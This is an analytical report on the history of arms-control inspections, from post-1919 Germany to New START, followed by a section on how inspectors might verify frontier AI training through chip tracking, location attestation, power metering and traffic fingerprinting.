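Some of Germany's worst violations were in the Soviet Union, where the inspectors had no right to go. Tanner describes German work there on tanks at Kazan, aircraft at Lipetsk and poison gas at Saratov. In December 1926 German Social Democrats leaked some of this to the Manchester Guardian. The Allies did nothing and withdrew the Commission on 31 January 1927. Marshal Foch, who headed the committee above the inspectors, certified that Germany had complied. Time's *Momentous Transition* reported that Foch knew this was untrue but thought Germany had disarmed enough to keep France safe.

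This was mainly a political failure. France wanted inspections to keep Germany weak, while Britain wanted to bring its soldiers home and return Germany to normal diplomacy. Under the Commission's original rules, France had four of the nine votes. In 1923 the Allies began requiring unanimity, which gave Britain a veto, and the work slowed. In 1925 the Allies signed the Locarno treaties with Germany, which guaranteed its western borders. A British member later called the Commission's withdrawal the price of Locarno. Keiger, in *Limiting arms, enforcing limits*, also blames disputes among the victors and the inspectors' lack of their own intelligence sources.

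Historians disagree about whether the effort failed. According to its publisher, Routledge, Shuster's *German Disarmament after World War I* (2006) argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten Europe. Tanner thinks the resentment they caused outweighed any gain in security. He also doubts that illegal training in the 1920s helped Hitler's army much, though secret research was more useful. Both could be right, since Germany was weak when the inspectors left, and when it began rearming more or less openly in 1932, its neighbours could see this and didn't stop it.

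### The Baruch Plan, 1946

When the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, it offered to give them up under international control. An American committee and its scientific advisers, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the first version of the proposal in March 1946. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), they thought inspection alone couldn't work. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to judge whether it was making fuel or bombs.

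Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN in June, kept this idea but added penalties. The earlier version had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and said no Security Council veto should protect violators. He warned that a state which seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time to debate a response. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto mattered less than Baruch believed, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

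Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning atomic weapons first and considering enforcement later, while keeping the veto (OSTI's *International Control*). The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect.

Each side's plan required the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, one of the authority's earliest tasks was to survey the world's uranium, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system was working. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining strengths were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium supplies. The plan required it to give up both while the Americans kept their bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check that the Soviet Union wasn't building a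 bomb.

On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission adopted the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Columbia Journalism School's *1946*). The plan then stalled because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. This first kind of failure, in which states reach no agreement, was immediately obvious. Its consequences appeared later, when the first Soviet bomb test, in August 1949, surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

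*Sharing the Atom Bomb* (Chace, 1996) treats 1946 as a missed chance and suggests that the Cold War might not have happened if Dean Acheson, who led the push for international control, had succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". They doubt that better diplomacy would have changed much and say success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries of equal strength.

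The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* examines Soviet cables from late 1946, which mostly support Zaidi and Dafoe's account. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned his government that it looked opposed to all verification. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for special inspection bodies under the Security Council. But in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. The proposal therefore looks more like an attempt to win the argument than a sincere offer. Support in Washington was weak too. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration was negotiating only for propaganda by mid-1946.

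### Three inspections or seven

Governments could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere from far away. Underground tests were harder to detect because a small one could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted a test ban that let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Alex Akalovsky, an American diplomat at the talks, recalled in ADST's *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) that Washington wanted the system to be foolproof.

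The United States and the Soviet Union had already tried going without inspections. They stopped nuclear tests in 1958 while they negotiated, and the pause lasted nearly three years, until Moscow resumed testing in September 1961 (CNA, *Working with the Adversary*, 2023). Time reported that a Western draft treaty included 180 monitoring posts, 19 of them in the Soviet Union, and at least 12 inspections there each year. Moscow had offered three inspections in 1960. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", and later offered two or three again. By February 1963, Washington had lowered its demand to seven, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*.

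Soviet diplomats said the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already accepted three inspections a year. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, denied this. He remembered telling Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, that the number would have to be nearer eight to ten than two or three. Dean was defending his reputation, so his account isn't neutral, but it gives the reasoning behind the American figures. The United States wanted one inspection for every five tremors that instruments couldn't identify. Soviet scientists estimated that there were no more than 60 such tremors a year, which would have meant 12 inspections.

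Suppose that five of the 60 tremors were secret tests, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always recognized a test when they reached one. With three inspections, the chance of catching at least one test would be

1 − (55/60 × 54/59 × 53/58) ≈ 0.23

With seven it would be about 0.47, and with 12 about 0.69. So the gap between three and seven was worth arguing about. But inspectors wouldn't have chosen at random. Most Soviet earthquakes happened in a few regions, and a tremor anywhere else would have stood out, so three well-chosen visits might have been better than seven random ones. Dean's objection to three was that the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve, and that after it used the first there would be a great debate about whether it could use the rest.

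The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued in March 1963 that by asking for only seven inspections, Washington had tacitly admitted that a treaty needed very few inspections. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, thinks both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a deal but factions at home held them back. Dean's letter suggests another obstacle. The Soviets offered "invitational" inspections, whereas he wanted compulsory ones. If Moscow could turn inspectors away from a site, compromising on five inspections would have settled very little.

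In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no inspectors and didn't need them, because each side could detect such tests on its own. The three countries never agreed on inspections for underground tests, so they kept testing underground for more than a quarter of a century.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

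A British draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site checks. The United States and the Soviet Union removed them when they negotiated the final text, according to CISSM, a security-studies centre at the University of Maryland. The convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but nobody is responsible for checking that states comply. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

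At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. In testimony published in the US House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the historian Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 facilities across Biopreparat and three ministries. This is the second kind of failure, an agreement without inspection.

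Western governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and outsiders couldn't prove otherwise. Western governments got much better evidence in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected (CISSM (2013)). George Bush and Margaret Thatcher then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who denied the programme existed. They waited about three years for an admission (CISSM (2019)). In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin referred vaguely to a "lag" in carrying out the treaty. That September a Russian deputy minister said the offensive work had run from 1946 until March 1992, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

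Soviet motives are harder to establish. According to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, American intelligence had fed Moscow false information about American biological weapons. This may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States was cheating too. But Leitenberg testified in 2014 that his interviews with former Soviet officials had convinced him the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Without inspections, neither government had a good way to correct its beliefs about the other. Some of that uncertainty remains because three Russian military laboratories have stayed closed to outsiders.

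In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol to add the missing verification measures. By 2001 they had a draft that would have required states to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. That July the United States, the country that had complained most about Soviet cheating, rejected the draft and the inspections it required. American officials said the visits would be unlikely to catch a cheat (a low p in the detection formula) but could expose biodefence work and company secrets (a high S). Supporters replied that even imperfect visits would make cheating riskier. In December Washington proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and work on the protocol ended.

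### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections by the IAEA. The inspectors mainly checked that uranium and plutonium stayed where Iraq said they were. They came about twice a year, mostly to the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad, and the declared material was always there.

After Israel bombed a reactor at Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site in 1981, Iraqi scientists began working secretly on ways to enrich uranium. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) didn't enter. The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it kept to the declared ones. Its member states had wanted inspections limited in this way, partly to protect their own nuclear industries from prying.

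The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The Security Council gave inspectors far broader rights, and an Iraqi defector told the Americans about the enrichment equipment. In June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying the equipment away from a military base while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also started a crash programme to make a bomb from its declared reactor fuel, hoping to finish before they could respond, which would have been a breakout.

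Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. That may overstate the secret enrichment work, which had produced less than a kilogram of enriched uranium, mostly far below weapons grade. Baker's claim fits the crash programme better, since Iraq already had the fuel. Either way, inspectors had missed a major violation, which is the third kind of failure.

Governments then greatly strengthened the system. The IAEA began using tips from national intelligence agencies and taking swabs that can reveal traces of secret work. In 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that requires states to declare more sites and makes it politically easier to inspect undeclared ones. Baker finds no known major failures among countries that accept the protocol.

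In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had produced plutonium more often than it had admitted. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, but North Korea refused, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty. The new detection methods had found a problem that the old ones might have missed, but other governments still had to decide how to respond. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

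### Detection and response compared

| Case | What needed checking | Who inspected | What went wrong | When it came out | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany after 1919 | Troops, weapons and arms factories | Allied officers | The Allies overlooked violations; Germany moved some work abroad | During inspections, and in the press in 1926 | Mainly no response; also missed violations and a suspension of access |
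| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Uranium and the plants that process it | Nobody; the plan proposed a UN authority | Neither side would take the first risk | Immediately | No agreement |
| Test-ban talks, 1963 | Underground nuclear tests | Nobody; the draft proposed international teams | The two sides disagreed over the number of inspections and probably over whether they were compulsory | Immediately | No agreement on underground tests |
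| Biological Weapons Convention | Work on biological weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme; the US later rejected inspections | 1989 to 1992; 2001 | No inspection in the treaty, then no agreement to add it |
| Iraq before 1991 | Nuclear material | The IAEA | Inspectors looked only at declared sites | 1991 | Missed violation |

Iraq is the clearest failure of detection, and more access would almost certainly have helped there. Detection also partly failed in the biological weapons case, though governments had chosen not to look, and even after a defector provided strong evidence, an admission took years. In Germany, the Allies knew enough to act but preferred not to, and more inspectors would probably not have changed that. The 1946 and 1963 talks provide no evidence of how well inspectors would have done, because governments never sent any.

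Outsiders learned about some of the most serious cheating in Germany, the Soviet Union and Iraq through defectors, a leak to the press or a defeat in war. These cases are well known because the cheating got so far, so they don't show that routine inspection is useless. If inspections deter a government from cheating, historians have little to write about. Secret programmes that nobody discovered are also missing from the record.

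These five cases were chosen because something went wrong, so they can't show how often verification fails. They also differ too much for anyone to isolate a single cause. Germany was a defeated country bound by terms it had no part in negotiating, and no one could impose such terms on the United States or China. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39*, an American government study, calls it "hazardous" to draw conclusions from agreements as varied as those made between the wars, and these five cases cover a much longer period and four kinds of weapons.

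## When did hostile blocs inspect each other?

The United States and the Soviet Union first gained the right to inspect each other in Antarctica, where neither had much to hide. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases there and let its main parties send observers to any station at any time. American observers visited Soviet stations in 1964. Neither superpower opened military sites at home to the other's inspectors until the late 1980s. Then, within five years, the two blocs agreed to inspect each other's army exercises, missiles, tanks and bombers, but almost none of these inspections still take place.

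### Counting from orbit

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One restricted defences against missiles, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither provided for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union each relied on their own satellites and other national technical means. The agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring, for example by blinding a satellite, and from deliberately hiding things from it.

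The negotiators limited launchers largely because satellites could count large structures such as missile silos. Warheads were harder to count because they are small enough to fit in a lorry. But both sides could still put more warheads on the missiles they already had, and they added thousands. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified by the United States, partly dealt with this by assuming that every missile of a given type carried the most warheads its owner had tested on that type.

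Mobile missiles were harder to count. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. It travelled on a large vehicle that its crew could hide and move quickly, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Satellites could photograph its garages, but couldn't show how many more missiles were in the woods.

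### Stockholm, 1986

In September 1986, 35 states, including every member of both blocs, adopted the Stockholm Document. It required states to announce exercises 42 days ahead if at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks would take part, but it didn't limit any weapons. A state that suspected a breach could demand an inspection, and the host couldn't refuse unless it had already accepted three that year. Up to four inspectors could arrive within 36 hours of the request and inspect for 48 hours.

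In August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the head of the Soviet General Staff, went to Stockholm to announce that his government would accept inspections. A year later, American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk. One reason the blocs started with military exercises is probably that inspectors learn much less from them than from a missile factory.

### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, about two-thirds of them Soviet. A total ban was easier to check than a limit would have been, because any missile an inspector found after the deadline was a violation.

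Inspectors first checked each side's declared inventory, then watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that the emptied bases had closed. They could also visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and ten for the last five. Each country used all 60 of its visits in the first three years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. A team of up to ten had to reach the site within nine hours and leave within 24. The team's leader and the lead escort both signed the report before the team left.

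Each country could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. About 30 Americans lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk, in Russia, and Soviet inspectors did the same job in Utah (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The Americans had an X-ray machine that could examine part of a missile inside its container. In early 1990 the two sides quarrelled over how to operate it, and the Soviets shipped some missiles without letting the Americans X-ray them. The two sides settled the dispute, and the treaty survived.

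### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The Votkinsk plant made the SS-25, a long-range missile that the INF Treaty permitted. The SS-25's first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The Soviets planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, where the missiles would sit in sealed canisters on mobile launchers. American negotiators worried that some of these canisters might contain SS-20s. Opening them all would have shown whether any did, but it would also have revealed a great deal about a modern Soviet missile.

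The two sides used the fact that an SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 only one. Plutonium in a warhead gives off fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall, so three warheads produce a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' history explains how inspectors used this:

1. In summer 1989 an American team visited one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s, and measured the neutrons coming from each type. Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmarks.
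2. At a converted base, inspectors measured the neutrons from outside each canister while their hosts watched. Both sides recorded the data.
3. If a reading was within 50% of the benchmark, the missile passed. If it wasn't, the hosts had to open the canister and show that the missile inside wasn't an SS-20.
4. Whatever the readings, inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the hosts to open.

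Suppose the benchmark for an SS-25 was 100 neutrons in a set time. A canister that gave 120 would pass. A hidden SS-20, with three similar warheads, might give about 300 and would clearly fail. The wide margin made false alarms less likely while still separating one warhead from three.

Opening one canister at random guarded against a cheat who could fool the detector. If a base had nine canisters and one held a disguised SS-20, inspectors would have had an 11% chance of picking it. With five disguised missiles, their chance of picking one would have been 56%. Hiding a single missile was therefore fairly safe, but it was of little military use, and hiding many was risky.

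The detectors revealed very little about how a warhead worked. An equipment list from the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which a later treaty set up, specifies neutron detectors surrounded by polyethylene. The plastic slows neutrons before the detector counts them, which removes most of the information about their original energy. The inspected side might still suspect that the detector did more than count neutrons. The later treaty therefore required inspectors to provide a sample of each piece of equipment for the other side to buy or examine, according to the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*.

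*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that radiation detection was the only INF Treaty check that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. It worked because one easily measured difference separated the permitted missile from the banned one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) argues that AI doesn't yet have an equivalent measurement.

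### Why Moscow let inspectors in

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had roughly as much long-range nuclear strength as the United States. Parity makes a deal more attractive, but the Soviets kept refusing most inspections for another decade, so parity can't explain why they changed their minds in 1986.

The balance in intermediate-range missiles changed shortly before the INF deal. In 1979 NATO decided to put 572 American missiles in Western Europe unless talks made them unnecessary. Moscow rejected Reagan's 1981 offer to cancel the deployment if it scrapped its own missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out when the first American ones arrived in late 1983. By 1987 Moscow had a strong reason to accept something similar to Reagan's offer, since the American missiles in West Germany could hit Soviet targets within minutes. This explains why Moscow wanted a ban, but not why it accepted inspectors.

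The Soviet economy was also in trouble. Growth had slowed since the 1970s, and in 1986 the price of oil, a major Soviet export, roughly halved. The American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders little choice but to retreat from the Cold War. They may be right about the retreat as a whole. But the economy explains Gorbachev's wish for calmer relations better than his views on inspection, since scrapping existing missiles saved little money and hosting inspectors cost some.

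Gorbachev's own choices best fit the timing of the Soviet shift toward accepting inspections. He took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000, and that summer, at the Stockholm talks, his government accepted inspections. At the Reykjavik summit in October it agreed in principle to intrusive on-site verification of a missile deal. By July 1987 it had also accepted data exchanges, observers at the destruction of missiles, and inspections of stocks and facilities. His predecessor, Konstantin Chernenko, had faced the same American missiles and much the same economy without making these concessions.

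Scientists may also have helped change Soviet policy. In July 1986 American seismologists working with the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up instruments near the Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts like this gave Soviet reformers ideas and allies. The project showed that foreigners could work near a secret site without disaster. But it was probably as much a result of the new policy as a cause, since it began only weeks before the Stockholm concession and the Americans needed Gorbachev's permission to come.

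None of these explanations is enough alone. Another Soviet leader in 1986 might well have kept the inspectors out, and Gorbachev would have had less to gain from letting them in if NATO had not deployed its missiles.

### Two whole blocs

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) is the closest to a verification agreement between entire blocs. Sixteen NATO members and six Warsaw Pact members signed it in Paris in November 1990. It allowed each bloc up to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. No country could have more than about a third of the two blocs' combined total (around 13,300 tanks, for example), so the Soviet Union could not fill its bloc's quota by itself.

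The members of each bloc had to divide its quota among themselves. Every country then declared where its units and stores were, and had to accept inspections in proportion to how many it had. Once the reductions were complete, the number of inspections it had to accept each year was 15% of its declared units and stores, so a country with 200 had to accept 30. NATO members planned their visits together so that two of them wouldn't waste inspections on the same tank regiment. The treaty also let countries inspect their own allies a few times a year, which was useful to East European governments that no longer trusted Moscow.

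Before the CFE treaty was signed, the Soviet army moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It also transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their equipment no longer counted. Western governments held up ratification until Moscow backed down in June 1991. By the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted over 52,000 pieces of equipment, and they carried out more than 4,000 inspections. A 1998 American report still found five former Soviet republics in breach, partly for denying inspectors full access, but concluded that the breaches had no military significance.

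The CFE treaty is weaker evidence than the INF Treaty that hostile blocs can inspect each other. INF inspections began in 1988, before the revolutions in Eastern Europe. Both blocs were still intact when CFE negotiations began in March 1989, but by the signing, communist governments had fallen across most of Eastern Europe. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union both dissolved before the treaty took effect in November 1992, so CFE inspectors never worked between two functioning blocs.

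### START and its successor

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, extended inspections to long-range nuclear weapons. Baker points out that the superpowers had first tried inspections on intermediate-range missiles, where less was at stake. The treaty allowed 28 routine inspections a year. In ten of these, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could keep the warheads covered to hide their shape.

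START I expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, took effect in February 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were (Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections*). By early 2023 the two countries had carried out 328 inspections. Baker finds no known major failures in the INF, START or New START systems.

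| Agreement | What inspectors could visit | How many inspections | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nothing | None | No longer in force |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | Military exercises | Up to three a year in each country | The Vienna Document replaced it in 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Missile bases and factories | 20 short-notice visits a year, later 15 and then ten, plus permanent factory teams | Ended in 2019 |
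| CFE treaty, 1990 | Army and air force units and stores | A share of each country's sites each year | Russia left in 2023, and most other parties have suspended it |
| START I, 1991 | Bases for long-range nuclear weapons | 28 routine visits a year | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | Bases for long-range nuclear weapons | 18 a year | Expired in February 2026 |

### What the treaty data show

In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days analysing arms-control data from the Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. The data cover 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015 and their 99 verification mechanisms, each of which is roughly one kind of check.

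Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, sorted the mechanisms by who did the checking. In agreements between two parties, the parties did the checking in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, the parties did it in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an existing outside body in 21%. International bodies of both kinds ran nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violator.

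Most of the two-party agreements behind the 95% figure were between Washington and Moscow, so it largely describes the habits of one pair of rivals rather than two-party agreements in general. The data also record rights in treaty texts, whether or not anyone used them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who worked with the same data, observe that states tend not to request challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect.

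They also report that all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means come from two-party treaties. But 22 states agreed to such a clause in the CFE treaty, so perhaps the database leaves that treaty out. They count 33 treaties where the other teams count 31, so their figures need some care.

*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how intensive each agreement's verification was, scoring it from 0 to 100 on six things: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of inspectors, whether inspections happened automatically, provisions on national technical means, and how much of a weapon's life the checks covered. START I scored highest at 58.69, followed by New START at 56.84 and the INF Treaty at 53.74. Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, but there were large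 exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which scored only 18.82.

Wan and colleagues chose the weights themselves, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. Small differences in the scores therefore mean little. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, less than the Biological Weapons Convention, even though the treaty gives observers almost complete freedom of access and the convention has no inspectors. Treaties seem to score higher for being long and detailed.

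Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to "political symmetry": Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks from each other. This explanation is plausible, but none of their six variables measures it. The two countries were also roughly equal in the 1970s, when they signed agreements without inspections.

### How the inspections ended

The INF Treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001, as planned. From 2013, the Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it, and a meeting of the treaty's compliance commission in November 2016 made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Continued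 inspections might not have settled the dispute, because the short-notice visits had covered only declared sites.

New START inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in August 2022, and Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now* (Drozdenko, 2026) describes this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. It was the fifth kind of failure, in which a state lets inspectors in and later shuts them out, and the cause had little to do with the inspections.

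Russia said it would keep to the limit of 1,550 warheads. Without inspections or Russian data, American officials could say only that Russia might have gone slightly over it during parts of 2024. A small excess would hardly have changed the military balance, but the uncertainty would have mattered more over time.

In September 2025 Russia offered to observe New START's main limits for another year, without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied to the offer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). He then called for a better treaty and for talks that included China. Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, until August. Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms negotiator,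 wrote that informally keeping the old limits would offer a little predictability but wouldn't bring inspections back (Straight Arrow News, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*).

Inspections had lapsed before, between START I and New START, but the two governments were already negotiating the next treaty then. In February 2026 they had no such talks under way (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026).

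On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Their joint statement, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits, inspections or timetable. Trump said that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons before China would stop building its own. But Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Even if Xi has dropped that condition, China has no experience of the mutual nuclear inspections that Washington and Moscow carried out for three decades.

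## What could inspectors check about frontier AI?

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre with existing methods. Confirming what those chips had been doing would be much harder, at least without seeing the models and data that a state most wants to protect. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this without such access, but engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of them.

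Suppose two rival governments agree to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties. One declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, these chips together do 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so they could reach the threshold in about three days. The other government's inspectors want to confirm that all the chips are there and that they do only the work the operator declares.

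### Counting chips from the factory

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. New chips come from only a few factories, while a secret data centre may be hard to find, and several small data centres can work together as a large one.

Each chip would get a unique identifier at the factory. A registry would then record every change of owner or location until someone destroyed the chip, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks such a registry needs some engineering but no fundamental research. When the chips reached the data centre, inspectors would check them against the registry and set up cameras so that nobody could remove chips unseen. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could start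 this immediately if governments let them in.

Owners of chips sold before the agreement would have to declare them, and any that they kept quiet about would become hidden capacity.

### Confirming where the chips are

A chip could also report its location by attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by a device about its location, state or workload. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it and returns. The server times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres of the server. Delaying the reply can make a chip look further away, but not closer. Timing replies to several servers narrows down the location.

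The inspectors learn only the chip's rough location, which a government may find easier to accept than a visit. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, costing under $1 million over several years. Ansari also notes that the H100's existing secure hardware could sign the replies.

All this assumes that the key stays inside the chip. A government that extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip anywhere. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security issue. Ansari doubts that even a government could afford to attack thousands of chips one at a time. He is probably right about a whole data centre, but a flaw that exposed every key at once would be much cheaper to exploit. He bases his favourable rating on a design study and cites no trial against a government that was trying to cheat.

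### Measuring power

Training uses a lot of electricity for a long time, and a meter can detect this without revealing anything about the model. BLOOM, an early open language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, or 150 kilowatts on average. But a climate simulation can produce a similar reading, and Ansari found no published study of how often inspectors using a power meter would mistake one for the other.

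Meters are more useful for checking the operator's accounts. The operator logs every job, and inspectors compare the total with the work the chips could have done. This accounting has to be very precise. In a 30-day month, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million. If inspectors could account for 90% of the month, the remainder would be just enough for an undeclared run above the threshold. If they could account for 99%, the same run would have to be spread over almost ten months.

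Software can try to identify what kind of computing job is running from its power use, network traffic and chip use. Ansari reports that one such system identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. At that rate it would misjudge about 50 jobs in every 1,000, and the users in that test weren't hiding anything. Nobody has systematically tested how well this works when someone disguises a training run as something else.

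Scher and Thiergart prefer a physical limit for chips that are only supposed to run finished models. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry text to customers but not the huge volume of corrections that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the operator's code. Ansari warns that newer training methods need far less data to pass between chips, so a limit that works now might not work for long.

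### Fingerprinting the traffic

In June 2026, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposed a way to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre without showing it to the inspectors. Every message passes through a device at the edge of the site:

1. The device overwrites any parts of the message's addressing information that the operator could use to hide a signal. It uses random numbers that the operator and the inspectors generate together, so neither can choose them.
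2. It holds the message briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of messages can also carry a signal.
3. It computes a hash of the contents, which is a short string that serves as a fingerprint. Anyone with the original data can reproduce the hash, but nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
4. It sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A splitter on the fibre gives the operator a copy, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving.

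Inspectors can later pick any hash and demand the data behind it. The operator sends the data to a secure facility, which recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the original.

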